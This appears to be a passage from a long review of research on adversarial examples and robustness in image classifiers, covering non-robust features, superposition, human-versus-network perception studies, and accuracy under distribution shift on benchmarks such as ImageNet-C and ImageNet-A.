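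Li and colleagues objected to the word "useful". Ilyas and colleagues had tested whether a feature helps a network predict labels, which is the task of supervised learning. Li and colleagues argued that a truly useful feature should also help with other kinds of learning, as the features people use presumably would.

They tested this with rebuilt images like those in the table of robust and ordinary features above, not the relabelled ones. They used supervised learning and three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a simple linear classifier to the network's internal outputs and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained when the same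 method had learned from the original images.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for images rebuilt from a robust network and 0.307 for images rebuilt from an ordinary one. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks that had learned different tasks, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of learning, and compared them to backdoors, meaningless patterns that an attacker plants in training images to trigger a chosen label.

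Unlike a backdoor pattern, which predicts the label only because somebody planted it, the patterns in the fixed-target experiment helped a network classify unaltered photographs. Li and colleagues define usefulness more strictly, so their results do not contradict that finding, but those results do limit what a supervised test score can show. If a network gets part of its score from patterns that help little with filling in a hidden patch or removing noise, its labelling accuracy is weak evidence that it has learned much else about the objects in the pictures.

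### Superposition as a cause inside the network

These experiments treat the network largely as a black box. More recent work looks for a cause in how networks store information. It uses "feature" in another sense, to mean a concept that a network represents as a direction in the space of its internal values. A layer with 20 units can fit only 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can store more concepts if some of the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that activating one concept also slightly activates those whose directions overlap with it.

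Most concepts are absent from an ordinary input, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can make it add up. Suppose a target concept has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 others, and the attacker may change each concept by 0.1. Changing the target directly adds 0.1 to its activation. Changing the other 50 in the right directions adds another 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument relies on the same kind of sum, but here the small weights come from the overlaps between concepts.

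Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity. With sparser data, in which fewer features are present at once, the networks stored more features in the same space, which is called superposition. Those networks were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples, with a temporary dip where features had settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Average interference between features in the ordinary network they examined was about twice that in its robust counterpart.

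Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, but their evidence from realistic networks is indirect because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a large image network and measure the effect on its robustness. They instead used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to describe a layer's activity with a few concepts at a time. The autoencoders described the activity of adversarially trained ResNet18 networks more accurately than that of ordinary ones, which Gorton and Lewis interpreted as a sign that the adversarially trained networks had less superposition. In the last stage they examined, images altered by PGD activated 2.8 times as many of the autoencoder's concepts as clean images did. Both results fit the hypothesis, but they cannot show how much of the vulnerability superposition causes. The small networks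 reconstructed their inputs rather than classifying them, so their "vulnerability" was an increase in reconstruction error.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification task in which the correct label can be recalculated after any attack. Each class has its own group of inputs, and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. The network must pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes.

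Suppose the matrix W maps the inputs to this layer, and the vectors wⱼ and wₖ are the directions that the network uses to score classes j and k. The most efficient change for raising the score of k relative to j is then proportional to

Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ).

With six classes in two dimensions, the changes PGD found had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the similarity was 0.92. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

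How often attacks transferred between networks depended on correlations in the data. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and attacks transferred only 5% of the time. When strong correlations between the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, attacks transferred 98% of the time.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a newer type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. From the overlaps between classes in that layer, they predicted which other classes an attack would also make more or less likely. Their predictions correlated with the observed effects at 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and at 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The two-dimensional networks classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 89.3% for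 the ten-dimensional ones, so the predictions were most accurate in unusually constrained networks. The explanation may still apply more widely, because increasing weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 without any narrow layer. They claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, and they present it as a complement to the other explanations.

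Their small task also weakens the link between transfer and predictive patterns. A network with enough dimensions had no adversarial examples, so the data do not force a network to be fragile. The errors came from compression, which makes them closer to bugs than to features, yet they could transfer almost every time. Transfer alone therefore does not show that a perturbation contains patterns that predict the label, since it can also happen because two networks share a weakness. Relabelling these attacked inputs and training a new network on them would test this directly.

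*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026), a small study, tries to join the two accounts. It used the same kind of network as Gorton and Lewis, but made 30 of the 100 features strong and the other 70 a thirtieth as strong, to stand in for non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 features at each of four levels of sparsity, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. On this account, robust networks have less superposition because they have dropped their non-robust features and have fewer left to store.

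The evidence for this plausible mechanism is thin. Elimadi is the sole author, the networks are tiny, and the sparsity levels came from a range where adversarial training already dropped more features than ordinary training. The task has no labels, so a "non-robust" feature here is just a weak one, whereas the non-robust features in photographs are interesting because they predict the class.

### Sorting adversarial examples into features and bugs

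Crawford and colleagues proposed a way to sort adversarial examples into the two kinds, if both exist, and so estimate how common each is. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and compare the copies' average output for the original image with their average output for the altered one. They divide this difference by the typical difference in output between real images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the copies treat the alteration like a real change of class, while a value near 0 means they hardly respond to it, so the error is probably a bug specific to the attacked network.

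To support this measure, they applied the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training to both kinds of altered image. Images from ordinary PGD kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time. Images built by Nakkiran's method, which do not transfer, went back to the original label 85.7% of the time. An error that disappears after a slight crop or rotation is unlikely to depend on a pattern the network uses to classify normal photographs.

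Crawford and colleagues found that the mixture of bugs and predictive features depends on the perturbation budget. In ordinary networks, weak attacks often exploited bugs, while stronger ones mostly changed predictive features. Adversarial training protected against the bugs at small budgets, and on CIFAR-10 the attacker needed a budget of about 32/255 to change the predictive features enough to succeed. These findings help reconcile the earlier experiments, since Ilyas and colleagues and Nakkiran had used different methods to search the same neighbourhood of each image. But the measure relies on transfer, so a weakness that all the copies share, such as the interference in Stevinson and colleagues' task, would count as a feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and predictive features to lie on a continuum.

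### What is now agreed

The central finding of the 2019 paper's relabelling experiment has held up. Nakkiran reproduced it, as did Crawford and colleagues, and Gorton and Lewis list it among the facts that any theory of adversarial examples must explain. Critics and defenders agree that some adversarial examples carry no predictive information, so the paper's title is wrong if read as a claim about every adversarial example.

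Evidence that networks can learn from patterns people do not recognise also comes from outside these attacks. Another *Distill* comment, by Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, described networks that learned to classify images from only their high-frequency part. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this as another example of such learning.

Researchers agree much less about causes. Stevinson and colleagues write that researchers expect several factors to contribute, while Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main one. Nobody has measured what share of an ordinary classifier's test accuracy depends on non-robust features. The ordinary and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of Ilyas and colleagues differ by 4.5 percentage points in accuracy, but this difference does not measure that share, because adversarial training may replace a fragile feature with a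 robust one that gives the same answer on most images.

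## Comparisons with human vision

Adversarial examples count as evidence against image classifiers because people still recognize the altered pictures correctly. Until about 2018, researchers mostly assumed this difference between people and classifiers without testing it.

Testing whether adversarial examples fool people is difficult because people's answers normally define what is correct. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) uses the label people give the unaltered picture as the correct answer. By this standard, people with unlimited time will seldom be wrong. Experimenters therefore limit people's time, or offer them only wrong answers, and measure whether the alteration makes them more likely to choose the attacker's answer. The results are mainly evidence about whether networks use the same features as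 people.

### Altered photographs shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), each followed by a burst of random patterns. Participants pressed one of two buttons to label each photograph, for example as "cat" or "dog". At this speed people make mistakes even on clean photographs, so a small influence can measurably change the error rate. The short exposure also leaves the brain little time to use its feedback connections, which the networks in the study lacked.

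The experiment relied on transfer because nobody can compute the gradient of a brain. The attack targeted ten ImageNet networks at once, with an added layer that blurred the picture away from its centre, roughly as the eye does. It changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is enough to notice. It succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time on two networks that had not been used to make the images.

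A change this large might cause errors simply by spoiling the picture, so Elsayed and colleagues included a control in which they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped perturbation is just as strong, but it changed the two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. Most people did worse with the original perturbation than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage.

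In another condition, neither answer was correct. A participant choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an image of an aeroplane that had been perturbed towards "dog". If the perturbation had no influence, people would choose "dog" half the time. For all three pairs of classes, they chose the attacker's label more often than that, which poor image quality cannot explain.

The effect was small. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe what appears to be the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They estimate that the intended perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control. They also ran the cat and dog test without a time limit on 50 other people, whose error rate was 13.5% with the intended perturbation and 8.9% with the control. They accept that the perturbations may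 partly have worked by covering details that people need.

### Smaller changes and no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then used much smaller perturbations, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the same scale, and let people look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture side by side. For example, one version of an omelette picture might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials, people chose which version looked more like a cat, and in others, which looked more like a truck. Because the choice that matched the attack depended on the question, people could not make it just by picking the more distorted image.

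With a perturbation budget of 2, people made the choice the attack was designed to produce on 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A network that was not used to create the images did so on 85.3%. If the perturbation determined some choices and the rest were random, it determined about 4% of the people's choices and 71% of the network's. This comparison is fairer than most because the attack had to transfer in both cases, although the test network was surely more like the attacked networks than any person is. Inattentive participants also bring the human figure closer to 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

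Two similar experiments, with 389 and 396 people, also found that altered images influenced people's choices in the expected direction. However, an image's effect on people correlated only weakly with its effect on a separate network, at 0.13 to 0.29 across the three experiments. People made few errors when asked to identify a single altered image, even at a budget of 16.

Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the perturbations' shared effect on people and networks to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This fits the finding that perturbations can carry patterns that predict the label, and it suggests that people are somewhat sensitive to those patterns. People also judged that images made with self-attention networks, the family that includes vision transformers, looked more like the target class than images made with convolutional networks. The self-attention network in the study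 relied somewhat more on shape, and its perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely.

### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to predict a network's mistakes. They told participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the name. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns that an algorithm had evolved until a network confidently labeled them as a bagel or a pinwheel. Such patterns have no correct label. They recruited 200 people for each of seven experiments and 400 for the last.

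Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who matched the machine more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often participants matched the machine on average.

| Pictures and choices | Chance | Average agreement with the machine | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
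| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, asked "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| Patterns like television static, 8 to choose from | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| Altered digits, 9 other digits to choose from | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
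| Photographs with a small altered patch, 2 labels | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| Altered three-dimensional objects, 2 labels | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

In the last column, someone who barely beat chance counts the same as someone who always agreed. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, guessing produces one match on average, so two matches were enough to count. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would have passed by this method. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the machine on half or more of the pictures. Agreement was still about five times the chance rate, which is too frequent to be luck.

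People's agreement with the network also depended on the alternatives they were offered. Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten of the fooling images with four labels for each, so chance agreement was 25%. With random alternatives, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. Agreement fell to 28.5% when the alternatives shared visible features with the image, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for a glowing orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano". The network had given its label a probability above 99% with all 1,000 ImageNet classes available.

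The choice of alternative labels biases each result. Random labels are easy to rule out, which raises people's agreement with the network, while labels that the experimenters picked by eye to suit the picture lower it. Together, the two results suggest that people use cues such as colour and curvature to narrow the list, but that these cues rarely lead people to a single label the way they lead the network to one.

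Another experiment used two fooling images for each of ten classes, one that people had picked as most like the class and one they had picked as least like it. People's agreement with the network was well above chance for the first group and below chance for the second. The low agreement in the second group was expected because of how the images were chosen, but the network was equally confident about both groups, so its confidence did not indicate whether a person would see any resemblance.

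### Whether the difference lies in the eye

Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the best-known adversarial photograph, a panda that a network labeled a gibbon. They also doubted that we can infer much about concepts from this. A network receives pixel values directly, while a person looks at a screen through an eye with limited sharpness and sensitivity to contrast. Some perturbations are too small to change any pixel on the monitor. A person who cannot see a perturbation does not have to ignore it to label the image correctly.

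In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone applied a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does under particular conditions. Someone who fails an eye test without glasses still knows the alphabet. Firestone argued that a fair comparison must therefore put similar constraints on people and machines before anyone treats a difference in behaviour as a difference in knowledge. Elsayed and colleagues constrained both by blurring the networks' input and cutting the people's viewing time.

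Zhou and Firestone had given people another of the machine's constraints by making them choose from a fixed list of labels. People can normally say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. A classifier has to choose a label and can't express that distinction, so part of its strange behaviour may come from the task.

Firestone's sense of "competence" is closest to the claim that a classifier has learned the features people use. His argument weakens the case that adversarial errors show a missing concept, because a network might have the concept and also respond to signals people cannot see. It gives much less support to the claim that a classifier is dependable wherever a person would be right, since a network that mislabels a panda because its input is too sharp still gives the wrong label.

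Sharper input also cannot be the whole explanation. Elsayed and colleagues used plainly visible perturbations and allowed for the eye's blur when designing them. These perturbations still misled networks they had not been designed against more often than not, but generally did not mislead people who had time to look. Dujmović and colleagues add that some attacks change only an object's colour or pose, which people see clearly but ignore.

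Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) found more similarity between human and machine vision by examining the perturbations themselves in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. For each photograph, they attacked 270 ImageNet networks using ten slightly noisy copies and averaged the 2,700 perturbations. The average often contained a faint negative of the object in the photograph, such as the outline of a shark. Participants who saw only these averages, scaled up to be visible, chose the correct object from a list of 20 options 80.7% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from guessing.

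The perturbations were recognisable because they reduced the contrast of the original object. This suggests that networks depend partly on the parts of a picture that people use. When Menn and colleagues kept only the part of the averaged perturbation inside the object's outline, the accuracy of four test networks fell from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%. When they kept only the part outside the outline, accuracy fell to between 61% and 69%. The recognisable perturbations are not evidence, however, that people see the wrong class in a perturbation, because the attack did not specify a target class. Averaging over so many networks also brings out what they have in common. A perturbation from a single network looked like noise, and a test network identified the object in it only about 5% of the time.

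### The range of images a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues compared people and networks in a different way, by measuring how varied the images are that a network confidently assigns to a class. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for class c as

{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }.

This is the set of all possible images, each with D pixel values, to which the network gives class c a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the probability passed 0.9. They collected up to a million such images and calculated the participation ratio,

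(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where each λ is the variance of the images along one of D perpendicular directions. Three directions with equal variance and none elsewhere give a ratio of 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2, because one direction dominates.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for photographs of a single class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for an ordinary network, and about 20 for photographs.

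Salvatore and colleagues propose that this difference causes adversarial examples. If the images that a network calls "cat" spread through nearly the whole space, some of them will be close to any picture of a dog. More robust networks should then have lower-dimensional sets that lie farther from any given image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, though even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. Most samples looked like noise, but a network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from classes with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced nothing recognisable, and its ratios ran from 1,397 to 3,016.

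The figure of 3,060 partly reflects the method. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, and for an ordinary network the search stops very close to the noise it started from. If it had started from photographs, it would presumably have stopped near them and given a far lower figure. A test on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, raises the same doubt, because a string of gibberish gave as high a dimension as "a photo of a bedroom". The experiment does establish that almost any noise image has a neighbour that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence.

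A set can also spread through a space without filling it. No image can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes, so the ten sets do not overlap, and on average each fills at most a tenth of the space.

To connect dimension with closeness, Salvatore and colleagues model a network's set as an ellipsoid with d dimensions. Its expected squared distance from a random image is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

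where R is a kind of average radius. For CIFAR-10, the first term falls from about 509 at 20 dimensions to 2 at 3,060. The second term depends on size. An ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions but a tiny radius has an expected squared distance of about 512, so it is as far away as a low-dimensional one. High dimension brings a set close to other images only if the set is also large. Salvatore and colleagues chose large radii to match their estimate of an ordinary network's set, so the model may describe that network well, but it does not make dimension the cause.

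The 18 networks cannot settle this either, because nobody varied the dimension while holding everything else fixed. The causation could easily run the other way, with robustness lowering the dimension. If a network ignores small changes, the search has to move farther from the noise before the probability passes 0.9, and the resulting images will look less like noise and probably vary in fewer directions. The threshold adds to this effect because robust networks typically give correctly classified photographs a probability of only 60% to 70%, so reaching 0.9 requires images more extreme than most photographs.

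The human side of the comparison is weaker still, because no people took part. Salvatore and colleagues use photographs of a class to represent everything people would accept as that class, but people also recognise drawings, cartoons and photographs with speckle on every pixel. The two sets of images also come from different sources, since the human set contains camera photographs and an optimiser produced the network's set. Among photographs alone, those that a network confidently classifies as cats would probably have about as low a dimension as cat photographs in general.

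People would surely not call the noise images cats, though, and Dujmović and colleagues had already tested similar images. They made static-like images that one of two networks confidently assigned to a class, then asked people which of three such images best matched a class name. People did no better than chance overall, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single image.

### How far the errors overlap

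Perturbations made for networks shift people's judgments in the same direction, but usually by only a few percentage points. People do not agree much more with networks even on images that many networks label the same way. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 fooling images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. When the other three labels shared visible features with the picture, people chose the networks' label less often than the 25% expected from guessing. When the other labels were chosen at random, agreement was again well above chance. People agreed more with one another than with the networks.

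Veerabadran and colleagues list several possible reasons why people resist these attacks much better than neural networks do. People learn from richer experience than collections of labelled photographs, use vision for many purposes, represent scenes as objects in three dimensions, and have many feedback connections in their brains. For each, they cite studies in which giving networks something similar made them more robust.

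Elsayed and colleagues leave open the possibility that people with unlimited time are also highly vulnerable, and that attacks designed for networks may just fail to transfer to them. A model closer to the brain could produce a better attack. Veerabadran and colleagues describe work by Yuan and others, who trained a network to match face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to alter pictures. Both people and monkeys responded as the network predicted, although the changes were not subtle. In all these experiments, the attacker could search only a model for changes that might also affect a person, so the results give only an upper bound on how robust people are.

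## Test accuracy under natural changes in the data

Attackers don't cause most changes in the images a classifier receives. Light fades, fashions change, and hospitals buy different scanners. A difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it later receives is called a distribution shift. The sampling argument for test scores does not cover these shifts, so only experiments can show whether a high score still predicts anything after one. These experiments provide the main evidence in favour of average-case accuracy. They test competence in the modest sense of reliability on data that is similar to the original data to varying degrees.

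### Rebuilt test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to build new test sets that differed as little as possible from the originals. They took 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the larger collection that the original creators had used, and 10,000 new ImageNet images from the photo site Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They also followed the original labelling instructions. They then used both the old and new images to test classifiers from a decade of research.

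| Classifier | Original test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10: random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

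Every classifier did worse on the new images, but the order of the classifiers hardly changed. In percentage points, the new accuracy was close to

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × original − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × original − 20.2.

A CIFAR-10 classifier that scored 95% on the original test set would therefore score about 88% on the new one, and one that scored 90% would score about 79%, so the gap between them would grow from five points to more than eight.

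Chance cannot explain the drops, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is at most about one point. Years of reusing the same test images might seem a better explanation. But later classifiers had had more opportunity to adapt to those images, so their advantage should have shrunk on new ones, and it grew. (Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reuse had inflated every score by about the same amount.)

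Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and found that small choices in selecting images greatly affect accuracy. Crowd workers had marked which candidate photographs showed a given class. When Recht and colleagues used the photographs that workers chose most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. When they matched the original set's selection rates, it was 11.8 points lower. The labels were correct in both cases. But the true ImageNet drop may be much smaller. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis by Engstrom and others of statistical bias in such replications, which puts the drop below 3.6 points.

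A simple model from Recht and colleagues shows how scores can fall while the ranking stays the same. Each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², accuracy is

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

With μ = 0 and σ = 1, classifiers with skills of 2 and 3 score 92.1% and 98.3%. If the average difficulty μ rises to 0.5, they score 85.6% and 96.1%, so the better classifier stays ahead and loses less accuracy. This result assumes that an image is equally difficult for every classifier of the same skill, which isn't true of images altered to mislead one particular network.

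"Difficulty" here means difficulty for networks. In a small test on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for networks as on the hardest original ones.

### When scores before and after a shift fall on a line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether the pattern holds for larger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. They converted both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, which made the points fall closer to a straight line. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains.

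| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to the rebuilt test set of Recht and colleagues | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images to later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras to new locations, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras to new locations, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |
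| CIFAR-10 to the same images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Training a model for longer, using more data from the same source or changing the model's size generally moved it along the line. For the shifts at the top of the table, raising the ordinary test score therefore reliably raised accuracy after the shift.

Results on hospital tissue images did not follow such a line. Miller and colleagues trained models to recognise tumours in samples from some hospitals and tested them on samples from a hospital outside the training data, where staining and imaging differed. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from the training hospitals scored from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

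Networks pretrained on other data do not always fall on the same line as networks without pretraining. Those pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 or satellite images did, but those trained further on the wildlife photographs followed a different line. ImageNet networks that labelled CIFAR-10 images without further training lost less accuracy on the rebuilt test set than the line predicts. Two versions of CLIP, pretrained on captioned pictures, were slightly above the line. It is also less clear which data count as familiar to such models, because a CIFAR-10 test set represents only a small part of their training data.

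Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can make test accuracy negatively correlated with accuracy on shifted data. Anyone who chose the model with the best test score would then tend to choose one that does worse on the shifted data.

Miller and colleagues also give a simple mathematical case that separates natural shifts from attacks. The data have two classes, each a normal distribution around its own centre. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the noise by γ, and also moves the centres by a distance β in a random direction. For a linear classifier in a space with many dimensions,

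Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, accuracy falls from 97.7% to 91.9%. The random movement hardly matters, because in high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the classifier's weights. With 100,000 dimensions and β equal to half the standard deviation of the noise, the movement typically changes the right-hand side by about 0.002.

An attacker who knows the weights can aim the same movement directly against them. That subtracts 0.5, and accuracy falls to 81.6%. A classifier with the same accuracy but different weights would lose less accuracy from the same movement, so the original test score no longer determines accuracy after the shift. In this model, a test score predicts performance after a shift because the shift does not depend on the particular classifier.

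### Artificial snow, blur and noise

A corruption benchmark damages test images in ways that cameras and weather might. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs, including snow, motion blur and pixelation. Each kind comes in five strengths. The quantity of interest is

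the average over corruptions c of P( f(c(x)) = y ),

where f is the classifier, x an image and y its label. Unlike robust accuracy, this averages over the changes as well as the images. The rules discourage training on the same corruptions, since the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network copes with damage it has not seen.

Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's error rate on each kind of damage by AlexNet's and averaged the results as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7. On clean images it made 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so its relative advantage was much smaller on damaged images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much the damage raised each network's error rate above its rate on clean images. The increase was about as large for the ResNets as for AlexNet, which means the newer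 networks made fewer errors on damaged images mainly because they made fewer errors on clean ones.

The ranking also changed in places, so a lower error rate on clean photographs did not always predict better performance on damaged ones. The network VGG-19 had a lower error rate than ResNet-18 on clean photographs, 27.6% against 30.2%, but did worse on photographs damaged by effects such as snow and blur, scoring 88.9 against 84.7 (higher is worse).

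### Unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues searched for errors without changing any pixels. They downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where users label pictures of wildlife. They deleted every photograph that two ResNet-50 networks classified correctly, along with any for which either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%. Then they picked clear pictures from the rest by hand. For dragonflies, the filter left 8,925 of 81,413 photographs, which were narrowed to a varied shortlist of 1,452 and finally to 80.

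The resulting collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 of these "natural adversarial examples". A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of them correctly, though ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues estimated that their graduate students would score about 90% on ImageNet-A. Pretraining on about 14 million labelled images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy to 11.4%, and the vision transformer DeiT-base reached 28.2%.

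Because the filter kept only failures, the 2.17% is not an estimate of how a classifier will perform on photographs from Flickr. The 100% success rate of the 2013 search has a similar limitation. The low scores of networks that had no part in the filtering are more informative, since they show that different designs share many of the same weaknesses. These errors also occur in pictures that people took for their own reasons, so artificial noise cannot explain them.

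Some errors have visible causes. Networks associated snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. In successive video frames of a swimming alligator, the predicted label changed among "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

### Classifiers with equal scores

An engineer who trains the same network twice from different random starting values usually gets nearly the same test score and treats the two classifiers as interchangeable. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on the JFT-300M dataset, varying only the random choices in the final stage of training. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between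 networks in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied settings and positions) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, two ResNet-50 networks chosen at random typically differ by about 0.1 points on ordinary images and 2.7 points on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary images was almost no help in predicting which network would do better on corrupted ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that have equally good test scores but behave differently elsewhere. Pretraining on a much larger collection of images raised accuracy under every kind of corruption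 but did not remove the problem.

These results are compatible with those of Miller and colleagues, whose line relates models with widely different scores. The 50 networks here had almost the same score, so the line cannot distinguish between them. The variation was also much smaller on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs, than under the harshest artificial damage. Even on ObjectNet, pairs of ResNet-50 networks with similar overall accuracy gave different labels for 51% of the images.

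D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in two medical systems. Ten networks that detected eye disease in photographs of the retina varied more in performance on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Ten networks for skin conditions varied in performance on one skin type by more than chance would easily explain, though D'Amour and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer prediction, still argues for such stress tests alongside ordinary scores. It also tries to narrow the choice between models by using what clinicians have learned from experience.

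### Shortcuts

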